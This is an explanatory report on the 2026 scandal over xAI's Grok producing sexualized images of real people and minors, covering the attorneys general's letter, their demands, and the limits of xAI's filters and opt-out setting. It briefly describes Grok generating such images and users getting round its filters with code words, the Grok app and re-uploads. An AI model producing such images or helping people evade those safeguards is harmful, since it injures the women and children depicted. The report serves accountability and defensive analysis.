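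X got more attention than an obscure app would have. The attorneys general explained why in a passage of their letter quoted by Social Media Today. They said other companies "are also responsible", but xAI alone among the major AI labs connects such tools directly to a social network with hundreds of millions of users. Officials with limited staff usually start with the largest source of harm, which doesn't require a political motive. The coalition was also bipartisan, so it is hard to dismiss as Musk's political opponents.

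### "Literally zero"

Musk opened his post of 14 January by saying he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok. Literally zero." Grammatically, "literally zero" refers only to the images Musk knew about, though it sounds like a count of Grok's output.

The word "naked" narrows the denial much further, because it excludes pictures of girls in bikinis, underwear or transparent clothing and of clothed children in sexual poses. Most of the pictures of minors that researchers had found on X were of these kinds, including the 30 that Bouchaud identified by hand. So was the picture of two girls that the @Grok account made on 28 December. The word "underage" excludes all pictures of women. Musk's denial could therefore have been literally true without contradicting any of the main complaints about the @Grok account.

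*Musk denies awareness of Grok sexual underage images* quotes Goodyear, a lawyer, on why Musk might have limited his denial to images of minors. Under the Take It Down Act, distributing sexual images of children carries up to three years in prison, compared with two for images of adults. Goodyear thought the "bigger point" was that Musk was directing attention to what users do.

TechRadar was not quite right to say that Musk was denying something nobody had accused Grok of. A week before Musk's post, WIRED had reported on about 800 items from standalone Grok that AI Forensics had recovered. Almost a tenth appeared to show very young, photorealistic people in sexual activity. On the day of the post, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and, as The Record reported, cited "photorealistic images of children engaged in sexual activity". These reports do not strictly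 refute Musk, because nobody can establish the age of a person who doesn't exist. But he could have read about the images in the press, so "not aware" is a weak defence.

The companies' own reports to NCMEC are harder to use against him because their totals, too, mix what users supplied with what Grok made. According to Oregon's complaint, reports from xAI and X Corp. together rose from 116,850 in December to 220,234 in January.

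The rest of the post contradicts itself. Musk wrote that Grok will refuse to produce anything illegal, but also that "adversarial hacking" of its prompts sometimes has unexpected results, and that the company fixes such bugs immediately. The picture of the two girls is a fair test of that last claim. The @Grok account posted an apology for it a few days later, but only because a user had asked for one. On 2 January Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) found no official acknowledgement from xAI, X's safety account or Musk. The companies say they began an inquiry on 28 December, the day of the picture. By their own account, they first placed a general restriction on such edits on 8 January, eleven days later.

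### The meeting and the unanswered letter

xAI was more forthcoming in private than its automatic reply to journalists suggests. Its representatives met several attorneys general shortly before the letter of 23 January. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Co-Leads Letter to xAI* (2026) describes a discussion of Grok's capabilities and of "the need for immediate changes", after which Sunday helped to write the letter. His office did not name xAI's representatives or disclose what they had offered. Sunday said he was "encouraged by xAI's willingness to meet", and the letter's signatories thanked the company for the meeting. They granted that its measures appeared to have reduced the number of images, but wrote that the measures might not be enough.

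xAI has published no reply to the letter, and neither the company nor the attorneys general have mentioned one in any public statement that has come to light. It may have answered privately, since the two sides were already talking and Sunday hoped for "ongoing discussions". The silence is still noticeable, because letters from the companies to a US senator and to a committee of the British House of Commons did become public that spring. California's dealings with xAI were separate. Bonta was not one of the 35 signatories, and he had sent his own demand a week before them, which California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) announced.

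The nearest thing to a public answer is the company's statement of 23 November, ten months after the letter. It was a response to the lawsuits, but the two states that had sued, Oregon and Virginia, had both signed the letter. The company said that it had "acted promptly" to tighten Grok's protections earlier in the year, and that classifiers now screen every prompt before Grok makes an image and check every image afterwards. That partly answers the attorneys general's question about how xAI would stop Grok from producing such pictures. But the company said the protections were designed to refuse "explicit images of minors or real people", while the attorneys general had also asked about people in bikinis, underwear and suggestive poses. It also did not mention their request that X users be able to prevent Grok from using their own photographs.

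## Why the attorneys general said the changes were not enough

The attorneys general sent xAI their letter on 23 January 2026, nine days after X's announcement and days after meeting with the company. State AG Report's *AGs Demand xAI Do More to Stop Grok Deepfakes* names four leaders: Democrats William Tong of Connecticut and Jeff Jackson of North Carolina, and Republicans Dave Sunday of Pennsylvania and Derek Brown of Utah. Jackson and Brown had set up a bipartisan AI task force in 2025, which first met the week before the letter.

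### Who signed

The North Carolina Department of Justice lists 35 signatories: the attorneys general of 31 states, the District of Columbia, American Samoa, the Northern Mariana Islands and the US Virgin Islands. Ten of the states are in the West (Arizona, Colorado, Hawaii, Idaho, Nevada, New Mexico, Oregon, Utah, Washington and Wyoming) and eight are in the Northeast (Connecticut, Maine, New Hampshire, New Jersey, New York, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island and Vermont). Seven are in the Midwest (Illinois, Kansas, Michigan, Minnesota, North Dakota, South Dakota and Wisconsin) and six are in the South (Delaware, Kentucky, Maryland, North Carolina, Oklahoma and Virginia). The three most populous states, California, Texas and Florida, are not on the list, though California was pursuing xAI on its own. The Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Demands Action from xAI* (2026) gives a total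 of 33 and Social Media Today gives 37, but neither number matches the list.

Hoodline's *New York Attorney General Letitia James Spearheads Charge Against xAI* (2026), an article labeled as AI-assisted, wrongly credits James with leading the group. She signed the letter and announced it on Monday 26 January. Caribbean Life's *AG James targets xAI over troubling Grok content* (2026) quotes her statement that she was "joining a bipartisan coalition of my colleagues". Several other offices also waited until that Monday to announce the letter, which is probably why some reports give that as its date.

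### Earlier letters to other companies

Most of these offices had already tried to stop deepfake NCII by other means. On 26 August 2025, 47 attorneys general wrote to search companies, such as Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, and to payment companies, such as Visa, Mastercard and PayPal. According to a summary by the National Association of Attorneys General, they wanted search engines to treat queries for deepfake NCII like queries about suicide or bomb-making, by warning users and steering them elsewhere. They wanted payment companies to refuse to serve people who sell the images or the tools that make them. All 31 states on the January letter had signed in August, as had American Samoa and the US Virgin Islands.

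That strategy suits an obscure nudify app, which needs search engines to bring in customers and card companies to process their payments. It does little about Grok, because X's users already had access to the tool and could use it for free until 9 January. So the attorneys general had to go to xAI directly.

The attorneys general had written to AI companies before, mostly about children. In 2025 Jackson asked Apple, Microsoft, Meta and others for safeguards against chatbots that have inappropriate conversations with minors. James and 41 colleagues sent large technology companies a similar request. In an earlier multistate letter to AI companies, which the South Carolina Attorney General posted, attorneys general argued that conduct unlawful for a person "is not excusable simply because it is done by a machine." The January letter applies much the same idea to images.

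### Why Grok in particular

Much of the attorneys general's January argument explains why xAI owed the public more than other AI companies did. The rest concerns whether the company had done enough by 23 January. Good evidence on one question may not help answer the other.

*35 State AGs Raise Concerns About Deepfakes with xAI* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the attorneys general began by expressing concern about deepfake NCII "wherever it is made or found". In a passage quoted by the newspaper group CNHI, they said Grok "merits special attention" because it had "promoted and facilitated" both the making and the publishing of the images and had made this "as easy as the click of a button".

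"Facilitated" is clearly accurate, because the @Grok account made and posted the pictures. "Click of a button" is a little loose, because most of the images that caused alarm came from typed replies, and even the "Edit image" button needed a typed instruction. Still, users needed no skill or special software and, at first, didn't have to pay. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, told The New York Times that earlier nudify tools never had Grok's "distribution, ease of use or the integration into a large platform".

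The word "promoted" is harder to justify. Musk had advertised the editing feature and shared a picture of himself in a bikini just as the surge began. That publicized the kind of picture involved, but he was joking about himself, and nobody has found him urging people to make such pictures of strangers. PhillyVoice's *Pa., N.J. attorneys general join push to halt nonconsensual sexual deepfakes* (2026) says that Nikita Bier, X's head of product, reported the highest engagement in the company's history over four days in early January. The figure suggests that X had no commercial reason to hurry, but it covers all activity on X and doesn't show how much came from the images.

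All of this describes Grok before the changes. The block X announced dealt most directly with public posting by the @Grok account, so that part of the complaint was weaker by 23 January. The complaint about ease had weakened less, because X had announced no restriction on the button itself.

### "A feature, not a bug"

The most serious charge in the letter is that Grok "seemed to be actually encouraging this behavior by design." The attorneys general concluded that the ability to make NCII looked like "a feature, not a bug" because xAI had built its text models to take part in explicit exchanges, given its image models a Spicy mode, and repeatedly used such capabilities as selling points.

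The facts about Spicy mode are sound, but they do not by themselves show that xAI intended to undress real people, because a company can set out to make pornography only of invented people. When the consumer groups tested Spicy mode, it did not work on uploaded photographs of real people, and users made the bikini edits on X by a different route. The best evidence linking Spicy mode to the undressing of real people is The Verge's test, which produced videos of Taylor Swift.

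Other design choices would have made a stronger case. xAI let anyone tag @Grok under another person's photograph, and X put an editing button on everyone's pictures without asking the people who had posted them. Unlike Spicy mode, these choices bear directly on consent, and they help explain the bikini edits. The attorneys general evidently saw the problem, since one of their demands was that X let users block Grok from their posts and pictures.

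The law firm Kelley Drye reads the attorneys general as not accusing xAI of "purposefully designing the platform for malicious purposes". Their wording mostly supports that reading, although it seems at odds with the words "by design". They used "purposefully" to describe the explicit text models, a point nobody disputes, but only "seemed" to describe the encouragement to abuse. Sources also differ on the tense of one phrase: CNHI, which quotes the passage at length, has "appeared to be a feature, not a bug", while the press releases have "appears to be". The present tense would imply that the capability was still there after the January changes.

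Some signatories of the letter went further in their own statements. In *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*, D.C.'s Brian Schwalb said that X had "encouraged and profited from" the mass production of deepfake pornography. In *Attorney General Nessel Demands Action from xAI* (2026), Michigan's Dana Nessel objected to tools that "deliberately make it easier to sexually exploit others". The Wisconsin Department of Justice, which signed the same letter, was far more careful. Its *AG Kaul, Bipartisan Coalition of AGs Demand Action from xAI* (2026) cites "public reporting" for the undressing and introduces the images of children with "It is alleged".

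Virginia developed the design argument in its November 2026 lawsuit. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that Attorney General Jay Jones alleged the companies had "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to push a "lagging product" on tens of millions of new users, and that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature." This argument is better than the January version because it supplies a motive and, while still mentioning Spicy mode, puts more weight on the missing safeguards, which can also explain the bikini edits. Virginia has yet to prove these allegations in court.

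A filter may be enough if the images resulted from an oversight. But if xAI wanted a permissive product and sold it as one, as the design argument holds, the filter works against the company's commercial interest, and officials have more reason to ask how long it will last. On the evidence available in January, xAI had plainly wanted Grok to allow sexual content. It is much less clear that the company wanted Grok to make sexual images of people who had not consented, though it had done little to separate those images from other sexual content.

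### Setting the benchmark

The attorneys general also wrote that xAI's "size and market share" made it a leader in AI, and that no other major lab connected such tools directly to a social network with hundreds of millions of users. They argued that whatever xAI did to prevent and remove NCII would therefore "establish industry benchmarks".

Both factual claims are open to question. Virginia signed a letter that described xAI as a market leader, then told a court ten months later that Grok was lagging. Meta, surely a major AI lab, also offers its assistant inside Facebook and Instagram. The @Grok account set Grok apart by publishing its edits under the original photograph. This narrower difference still supports the signatories' point because it explains why the harm on X was so public, but it concerns one feature more than the size of the company.

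The attorneys general can help make the prediction about benchmarks come true. Kelley Drye expected them to ask other AI platforms for the same protections, and xAI's practice would then become a standard because officials treated it as one. Eight US senators had already written to X and several AI developers on 13 January about "bikini" and "non-nude" images, according to the National Law Review. A weak response from xAI could have given those other companies an excuse to do as little.

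This bears on how demanding officials should be, but it doesn't show whether the January measures worked. The same is true of a passage about money in the Oklahoma Attorney General's *Drummond demands xAI take action to protect children* (2026). The signatories remind xAI that it is investing "tens of billions of dollars" in AI and must "devote sufficient attention and resources" to avoiding such abuse. Investment on that scale rules out the objection that better safeguards cost too much, but technical difficulties remain, such as telling a real person from an invented one.

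### Women, girls and children

The attorneys general called women and girls the "overwhelming target" of NCII and asked xAI to protect them especially. Counts of Grok's output support this description: 81% of the people whom Bouchaud's classifier found in minimal attire appeared to be women. Before the surge, Ding and Suresh (2025), in *The malicious technical ecosystem*, had cited several studies for the claim that AI-made nonconsensual intimate images disproportionately "harm and silence" women and girls, along with LGBTQ+ people and racial minorities. The August letters had also stressed the effect on women and girls, citing a figure that 98% of fake videos online are deepfake NCII, though that figure measures how much fake video is sexual, not who appears in it.

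The attorneys general wrote that people use nudify tools to "embarrass, intimidate, and exploit" others by taking away control over how their bodies appear. The D.C. Attorney General quotes the signatories as saying that the images were a means of harassing "public figures and ordinary social media users alike". On that view, a picture can harm a woman even if it shows her in a bikini rather than nude. The word "silence" helps to explain this approach, since a woman who finds such a picture under her own post may well stop posting. The attorneys general therefore counted bikinis, underwear and suggestive poses as intimate, and a filter that caught only nudity would not have satisfied them.

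The attorneys general wrote that, "most alarmingly", Grok had altered images of children to show them "in minimal clothing and sexual situations." Kelley Drye reports that they also referred to thousands of images of children "in minimal attire". That phrase matches the category AI Forensics used, although Bouchaud found only 30 such images of girls or young women in his sample of 20,000.

"Thousands" is still a fair description. The same share of the 4.4 million images in the New York Times count would be about 6,600, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate was higher. Both figures are well into the thousands, though they cover periods that only partly overlap and depend on how old the people in the images look.

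Children cannot consent to sexualized images, so reducing the number of these images is a weaker defense. If the January measures had cut them by a hypothetical 95%, from a starting rate of 6,600 in nine days, Grok would still have been making about 330 every nine days. An official could accept that the measures had helped a great deal and still find that number intolerable.

### "May not have completely solved the issues"

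The attorneys general were cautious about whether xAI's changes were enough. They recognized that xAI had "implemented measures intended to prevent" nonconsensual intimate images, wrote that X "claim[ed]" to have blocked bikini edits, and said they were concerned that these efforts "may not have completely solved the issues." Although they signed the same letter, their press releases vary more than one would expect.

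| Source | On the measures so far | On what was still needed |
|---|---|---|
| The letter | "may not have completely solved the issues" | "all available additional steps" |
| North Carolina Department of Justice | "appear to have reduced the number of sexualized images" | xAI should ensure that they are effective |
| Pennsylvania Attorney General, Michigan Attorney General, D.C. Attorney General | "limited measures that appear to have reduced the volume" | Assurances that they are "effective, durable, and consistently enforced" |
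| Oklahoma Attorney General | The same | Assurances that they are "effective and enforced" |
| Wisconsin Department of Justice | The same, but only as something xAI "has indicated" | "effective, durable, and consistently enforced" |
| James, in Caribbean Life | xAI "claims that it has made changes" | "more must be done" |

James was the bluntest, giving xAI no credit for a reduction and treating the need for more action as settled. Caribbean Life went further, reporting that the attorneys general found the changes did not sufficiently protect users, but that is the newspaper's paraphrase. In the letter, the attorneys general wrote "may not", expressing doubt and asking for proof.

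A single remaining image would be enough to support the claim that xAI "may not have completely solved" the problem, and xAI could learn little from that claim about where its measures fell short. In their announcements, North Carolina and Pennsylvania, two of the leading states, mention no tests of Grok by their own staff, and none of the offices in the table quantified the reduction they acknowledged. Kelley Drye noted that most of the signatories had not announced a formal investigation and were relying on "the power of the pen and press". Without an investigation, they could not compel xAI to produce its records, which may be why they wrote so cautiously.

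The attorneys general still had reason to doubt the changes, because xAI knew how its filters worked and how often they failed but had told the public neither. The party with the information should normally supply it. The attorneys general could also have cited public evidence that supports "not completely solved" more firmly than anything in the press releases. On 15 January the Associated Press could still get pictures of people in bikinis from a free account, and X's announcement had placed no restriction on standalone Grok.

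Meeting the standard of "effective, durable, and consistently enforced" would take more than a low number of images in one week. The offices did not define the phrase, but each term corresponds to a known weakness in xAI's safeguards. Users had already got around earlier filters with code words, so a block that worked on "bikini" might not be effective against the next substitute. The changes might not last, because xAI could loosen a setting as easily as it had tightened it, as the consumer groups had warned in August 2025. Enforcement was inconsistent as long as the same request could fail on one route and succeed on another. A fall in the number of public posts, which is what outsiders could see, would not show that xAI had fixed any of these weaknesses.

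The attorneys general asked that the safeguards "do more than place NCII creation behind a paywall". This concern was partly out of date, because X had said on 14 January that the block on the @Grok account applied to subscribers too. It would still have been fair if they doubted that the block worked or were thinking of other ways of making such images.

### The pictures already on X

Blocking new images, even perfectly, would not have removed the existing ones. The attorneys general wrote that xAI, having let its tools "run rampant for a time", "must do more than disable their use". According to Kelley Drye, they cited as evidence X's failure to act on users' requests to take down nonconsensual images. Maddie, the pre-med student, gave Bloomberg a similar account of her own reports to X.

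This is the strongest part of the argument because it holds however well the January measures worked. Those measures applied only to new images. X promised in its announcement to remove CSAM and nonconsensual nudity, but that was already its policy, and many of the disputed pictures showed no nudity. Nobody has published how many images were still up on 23 January, so the scale of the failure is unknown.

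xAI could have answered that a mass deletion would be crude. The company had no record of who had consented, and some users had asked for pictures of themselves. That is a real difficulty, but a smaller one than platforms usually face with abusive images. A single account, which xAI itself ran, had posted the pictures, so the company could list all of them and see whose post each one had appeared under. It could have hidden every sexualized edit that a stranger had requested and restored any that the person pictured wanted back. The copies that people had already downloaded were beyond its reach.

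## The further safeguards the attorneys general demanded

The attorneys general ended their letter with five demands. They wanted xAI to explain how it would stop Grok from producing NCII and CSAM, eliminate the images Grok had already made, and suspend the users responsible and report them where appropriate. They also wanted to know how X users could keep Grok away from their content, and how xAI's safeguards would do more than put the images behind a paywall. Several press releases, including the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Demands Action from xAI over Grok’s Creation of Nonconsensual* (2026), omit the paywall demand.

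The demands set no technical standard. xAI did not have to keep Grok's failures under any particular rate or pass any particular test, and it could have answered the whole letter with a document. Kelley Drye calls the demands "requests for information" within a continuing dialogue. This approach has some merit, because people are likely to ask for something just outside a rule as specific as X's own, which refers to "revealing clothing such as bikinis." But nobody can say for certain whether xAI has met a given demand.

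William Tong, Connecticut's attorney general, said the group was "prepared to pursue all available legal remedies" if the abuse continued. Oregon and Virginia followed through with lawsuits in November. Duncan (2026), in *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok*, announced the suits and wrote that the two states were seeking "significant new protections", so whatever xAI had done in the previous ten months evidently did not satisfy them.

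### A Grok that cannot make the images

Caribbean Life, which gives the fullest wording of the demand about new images, reports that the attorneys general wanted xAI to take all necessary measures so that Grok no longer produces CSAM or NCII, including pictures of people in bikinis, underwear, revealing clothing or suggestive poses. X's edit block of 14 January covered only revealing clothing in edited photographs, and only on the @Grok account. The demand also covers poses, images generated from text, and every country and way of using Grok.

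Connecticut and the District of Columbia used stronger wording in their press releases, saying Grok should be "no longer capable" of producing such images. Taken literally, that is close to impossible for a general image editor. A model that can draw swimwear and preserve a face can do both at once, and xAI could remove either ability only by retraining the model, which would spoil it for ordinary uses. In a California class action, a survivor of child sexual abuse alleges that xAI trained Grok on images of that abuse (Hutchinson, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*). If that is true, a full remedy would require removing the images from the training data as well as filtering Grok's output.

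In practice, then, meeting the demand requires filters, and filters make errors. A filter that caught 99% of the 1.8 million sexualized images of women in the New York Times count would still have let through 18,000 in nine days. If it had also wrongly blocked 1% of the other 2.6 million images, it would have refused about 26,000 mostly harmless requests. Both percentages are hypothetical, and a real filter might do better or much worse. Tightening the filter would let through fewer sexualized images but block more harmless requests.

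Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, told the US broadcaster NPR that "clever and motivated users" will look for ways to fool a company's existing list. Musk had challenged users to break Grok's image moderation, and several quickly did.

A filter must judge whether the person in a picture is real, which the picture itself does not show. After X announced its new rules, a subscriber replied by asking Grok to put the announcement "in a bikini", and Grok posted a picture of a woman wearing one. Molla judged in *X says it's stopping Grok from putting real people in bikinis* that the woman did not appear to be a real person. Software can do little better than judge a private individual by appearance unless it can recognize her face, and a company able to recognize everybody's face would create a serious privacy problem. xAI can treat everyone in an uploaded photograph as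 real, but doing the same for pictures made from text would mean giving up erotic images of invented adults, which it has wanted Grok to allow.

Consent is even harder to verify, because a woman who wants to see herself in a swimsuit and a stranger who wants to humiliate her can upload the same photograph and type the same words. xAI could ask the user for a live selfie and allow the edit only if the faces match. That would let people alter pictures of themselves, but xAI would have to collect a great deal of facial data, and a determined abuser might fool the check with a video of the victim. It would be simpler to refuse sexualized edits of all real people, even those who consent.

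That course would also make age estimation much less important. If Grok refused to sexualize any real person, it would not have to determine whether a girl in a photograph is 17 or 19. Age would still matter for invented people, who have no true age, and a cautious company would refuse to sexualize any who look younger than, say, 25. Molla, who did not subscribe to X, was able to make the woman in the bikini picture "younger", although a request to do that is a clear warning sign.

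Asking users the age of the person in a photograph would not solve much. In one of the lawsuits Hutchinson describes, a Wisconsin woman alleges that Grok made sexually explicit images of her from a photograph taken at her middle school graduation, when she was 14. A user could truthfully have answered that she was now an adult.

The attorneys general's broad definition also makes it easy to block ordinary swimwear photographs by mistake. If someone asks to brighten a beach picture or remove a stranger from the background, a filter that checks only the result will detect a person in a bikini. A better check would compare the picture before and after the edit, and refuse if the person ends up wearing less. It would allow the brightened beach picture and block the usual January request to show someone in less clothing. It would miss changes of pose, or a larger bust under the same dress, so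 xAI would need separate checks for those.

xAI has customers pulling in the other direction. Novak (2026), in *'I Want Everything Completely Uncensored'*, obtained complaints about Grok that people had sent to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and the title gives the flavor of some of them. This matters for the attorneys general's wish that the safeguards be durable, since every wrongful refusal gives xAI a commercial reason to loosen the filter.

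In November xAI said it now screens every prompt and every finished image. This is the right kind of system, but the company has published no failure rate. The simplest option, which Engadget's *You can (sort of) block Grok from editing your uploaded photos* recalled in March, was to turn image generation off until xAI had a reliable fix. The company has instead improved the editor. iClarified's *xAI Launches 'Imagine Image 2.0' With Advanced Editing Tools for Grok* (2026) reported in August that the new version brought more precise editing to Grok's website and iPhone app. Improving the editor is fine if the filter is good, but it gives the filter more to catch.

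### Removing the pictures already made

X's January measures did not address existing images. The attorneys general urged the company to honor people's requests to take images down and asked how it would eliminate the content without waiting for requests. Fortune (2026) reported in early January that many victims said X had not answered their reports and that the images had stayed up. Since May, federal law has required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a request, as The Center Square's *Nessel joins 35 AGs pressing xAI on sexual AI images* explains, but someone still has to find each image and request its removal.

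The @Grok account's own posts are easier to remove than the copies that people saved and reposted from their own accounts, sometimes cropped or with text on top.

The usual method for finding copies is hash matching. Software reduces each picture to a short code, called a hash, and compares it with the codes of pictures that moderators have already identified. An ordinary file hash is no use for this, since changing one pixel produces a completely different code. Platforms therefore use perceptual hashes, which come out similar when two pictures look similar. PDQ, a perceptual hash that Meta released in 2019, works roughly like this:

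1. The software shrinks the picture to a small gray square, discarding color and fine detail.
2. It measures the broad patterns of light and dark and records them as 256 ones and zeros.
3. To compare two pictures, it counts the positions at which their codes differ. Identical pictures differ at none, and unrelated ones differ at about half.
4. If the count is below a chosen limit, often around 31, the software treats the pictures as the same.

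A copy that someone has resized or saved at lower quality will usually still match. Heavy cropping or mirroring may defeat the comparison.

Grok's edits make the limit unusually hard to choose. If Grok changed only a woman's clothes, the fake has the same background, pose and lighting as her original photograph, so the two codes may be close. X might then take down the original along with the fake if the limit is generous, but a strict limit would miss more of the altered copies. People could check the doubtful matches, though with so many images that would take a large staff.

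Hash matching on X also does not cover pictures in standalone Grok. xAI could delete those pictures from its servers and disable any links to them, but most of the people in them don't know the pictures exist. Services that share hashes between companies have the same limitation, because the person usually has to supply the picture first.

A woman without an X account is in the worst position to report a fake image of herself. A stranger may have made it from a photograph her friend posted, and she may hear about it from a colleague weeks later. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, lists three ways to complain: X's reporting tools for posts on X, a flag icon inside Grok, and an email address for Grok's support team. The flag is little help if the picture is in someone else's private chat. To serve her properly, the companies would need a form that anyone can use without logging in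 and that accepts a description of the source photograph when she has no link to the fake.

"Eliminate" also needs care, because if the companies erased every image and prompt at once, they would destroy evidence that the police, or the women themselves, might need against the users. It would be more sensible to take each image down, keep a sealed copy with the prompt and the account that made it, and delete that copy once it is no longer needed.

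Little is known about what the companies have done. X removed 126 posts after Canadian reports, but no other figure is known, and there is no sign that X reviewed everything the @Grok account posted in January. Jeff Jackson of North Carolina had asked for something close to that when he said, in his state's Department of Justice announcement, that xAI must "remove the existing images now".

### Suspending and reporting the users

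This demand is closest to what X had promised in January, and CNHI notes that the company stressed it was already doing such work.

The attorneys general went further mainly by widening the group of users xAI should act against, though it isn't clear how far. Caribbean Life reports that they demanded xAI suspend users who "created these materials", which would include someone who edited a photo to show a colleague in a bikini. The D.C. Attorney General refers only to users who generated "illegal content", a much smaller group in states where the bikini picture is lawful. State AG Report applies "where appropriate" to reporting users but not to suspending them. That is probably the best reading, because a platform can suspend users for breaking its own rules, but it makes little sense to report them to the police if they have committed no crime.

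Users who made requests through the @Grok account are easy to find because each request was a public reply from a named account. It is harder to decide what to do with them, since some had asked for pictures of themselves or of people who had agreed, and others had tried to get around the filters because Musk had challenged them to. Permanently banning that second group for "circumventing safeguards" would look rather unfair, at least if their test pictures showed nobody real. A suspension from X also does not necessarily keep someone out of standalone Grok, and a banned user can open a new account with another email address.

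Reporting works best for images of children, because US companies can send everything to NCMEC, which has no equivalent for images of adults. If a man in one country uses Grok on a server in another to undress a photo of a woman in a third, xAI has to work out whether anyone has broken a law, which country's law it is and which police force would take the case. According to Oregon, most of xAI's 2025 reports were unusable at first, so reporting every bikini edit could easily make the police's job harder.

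Since January, the company's most visible action on the list has been pursuing users through suspensions and lawsuits. Rankin quotes the company as saying it responds to attempts to break its safeguards by "actioning accounts and notifying law enforcement". It has not said how many accounts it suspended over the January images or how many adults' cases it sent to the police. Hutchinson reports that, in the lawsuits over Grok's images, the company denies responsibility on the ground that its users generated them. The company also has some self-interest in going after users, because being seen to do so makes that defense look better.

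### Keeping Grok away from one's own pictures

The attorneys general wanted X users to control whether Grok could edit their content. At a minimum, according to Social Media Today, users should be able to "easily prohibit" the @Grok account from answering their posts or editing their images when somebody else asks. The "Edit image" button had launched without an opt-out, and X's announcement of 14 January did not mention any such control.

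X added a "block modifications by Grok" setting in March 2026 without announcing it. Social Media Today was the first to notice it, in the menu for uploading a picture or video, and Weatherbed (2026) tested it for The Verge in *X says you can block Grok from editing your photos*. In X's iPhone app, the user taps a paintbrush on the picture's thumbnail, then a flag icon, and switches on the setting. According to the small print underneath, it applies only to the @Grok account.

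Weatherbed posted a protected picture and tried to edit it from other accounts. The protection stopped paying subscribers from getting an edit by tagging @Grok under the picture, which free users already could not do. But with a free account, she could long-press the picture in X's iPhone app and choose to edit it with Grok. This opened it in the separate Grok app, which did not block the edit. She could also save the picture, post it again in the same thread and tag @Grok under the copy. The protection setting did not appear when she uploaded from the web, and it was not available for pictures already on X.

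Weatherbed was testing whether the setting stopped edits in general, which is separate from any filter against sexualized edits, so this doesn't show that Grok would have undressed her. But the attorneys general had asked about edits in general too, since a person may object to any edit by a stranger.

The attorneys general's minimum concerned only the @Grok account, and the setting does block tagged edits of new pictures posted from an iPhone. The complaint that it leaves the Grok app open therefore concerns their broader demand for control. The setting still falls short of the minimum, because users have to switch it on for each picture and it doesn't protect anything they posted before. X also labels it as a block on modifications and doesn't promise that @Grok will stay out of the conversation. Whether the setting is "easy" is disputed. Engadget thought X had not buried it, while Weatherbed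 found it hard to locate. Most people would not call it easy, since it takes two unlabeled icons per photograph and works on only one kind of phone.

A better version would be a single switch that protects the whole account, covering old and new posts and every way of reaching Grok from X. To address re-uploads, X could store perceptual hashes of protected pictures and have Grok check each photo it receives against them. That would catch undisguised copies, and most users would not bother to disguise them.

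Even this would protect only people who have X accounts, and only in pictures they posted themselves. If a newspaper or a school posts a photograph, the person in it can't use the setting to protect it. xAI could let anyone register their face so that Grok refuses to edit it, but people would then have to give images of their faces to the company that caused the problem. A general block on sexualized edits would protect these people far better than any setting.

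Whether people are opted in by default matters as much as whether they can opt out. *Here's how to block Meta from using your Instagram pictures* (Dent, 2026) explains that Meta's image tool Muse Image, launched in July 2026, automatically opted in all public accounts. People could opt out, much as X's users could by then. The backlash was immediate, and within days *Meta Disables Misguided AI Image-Grabbing Feature* (Barmann, 2026) reported that Meta had withdrawn the feature that let people manipulate others' public pictures. A large social network could therefore drop this kind of feature quickly when it chose to. In March, after a far worse scandal, X was still offering free users a way to send other people's photographs to the Grok app. No reports since then have described X extending its own opt-out setting.

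### More than a paywall, on X and in Grok

The attorneys general also asked xAI to ensure that its safeguards reduce the production of NCII throughout X and the Grok platform, rather than just placing it behind a paywall. Lawmakers and victims had objected to the paywall as soon as it appeared. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) quoted two of their descriptions, "insulting" and "not effective", in its headline.

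The basic objection is sound, because a paywall limits who can make an image but not what the image shows. The woman pictured is no better off if the man who requested the image paid $8, and that price will probably not deter someone who is stalking or blackmailing her. A paywall does reduce the number of casual users, and it may make the rest easier to trace, as X argued. According to a report carried by LexisNexis, X had called it an "extra layer of protection". It would be unobjectionable as an addition to a block that also worked for paying users, but as of 9 January no other layer had been announced.

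The more useful half of this demand is the part covering all of X and Grok, since X's edit block already applied to subscribers. That part is also easier to meet than it sounds, because all four routes to an image used the same generator. xAI could put one set of checks on the generator, so that a request got the same result on every route. Public posts may warrant further restrictions, but it is hard to think of a good reason for the app to have weaker restrictions on undressing real people. Fewer people see the images made in the app, but those images seem to have been more explicit.

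The companies say their protections also cover standalone Grok. But in March, xAI put Grok Imagine behind another paywall and presented this to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada as a safeguard, although the attorneys general had asked in January for the opposite emphasis.

### The latest known position

| Demand | January measure | Remaining gap | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make Grok unable to produce NCII or CSAM | Block on bikini edits by @Grok; geoblock where images are illegal | Poses, pictures made from text where legal, and other routes | In November the company said it screens every prompt and image; no failure rate published |
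| Eliminate existing images | Existing removal policy restated | Pictures without nudity, reposted copies, images in standalone Grok | 126 posts removed after Canadian reports by 6 March; no worldwide total known |
| Suspend users and report them where appropriate | Suspension "where appropriate"; CSAM reports "as necessary" | Images of adults, banned users who return | At least three lawsuits against users by late November; number of suspensions unknown |
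| Let X users control Grok's edits | None | Old posts, web uploads, re-uploaded copies, the Grok app, people without accounts | Since March, an iPhone setting for each new picture that stops only edits by tagging @Grok |
| Do more than add a paywall, across X and Grok | Edit block on @Grok applied to subscribers too | No announced edit block on the "Edit image" button or standalone Grok | Grok Imagine limited to subscribers from March; company says its classifiers cover every image |

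## Tests of whether Grok still produced the images

X announced its new rules late on 14 January, and reporters tested Grok that evening. They and others kept getting sexualized images of real people from it for months. Over the same period, the @Grok account posted far fewer such images on X. Both findings are well supported. Most testers used standalone Grok or the private chatbot inside X, while the decline was in @Grok's public posts.

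### The fall on the public account

AI Forensics found people in minimal attire in about half of @Grok's images from the turn of the year. When it checked images from 13 and 14 January, the share had fallen below 10%.

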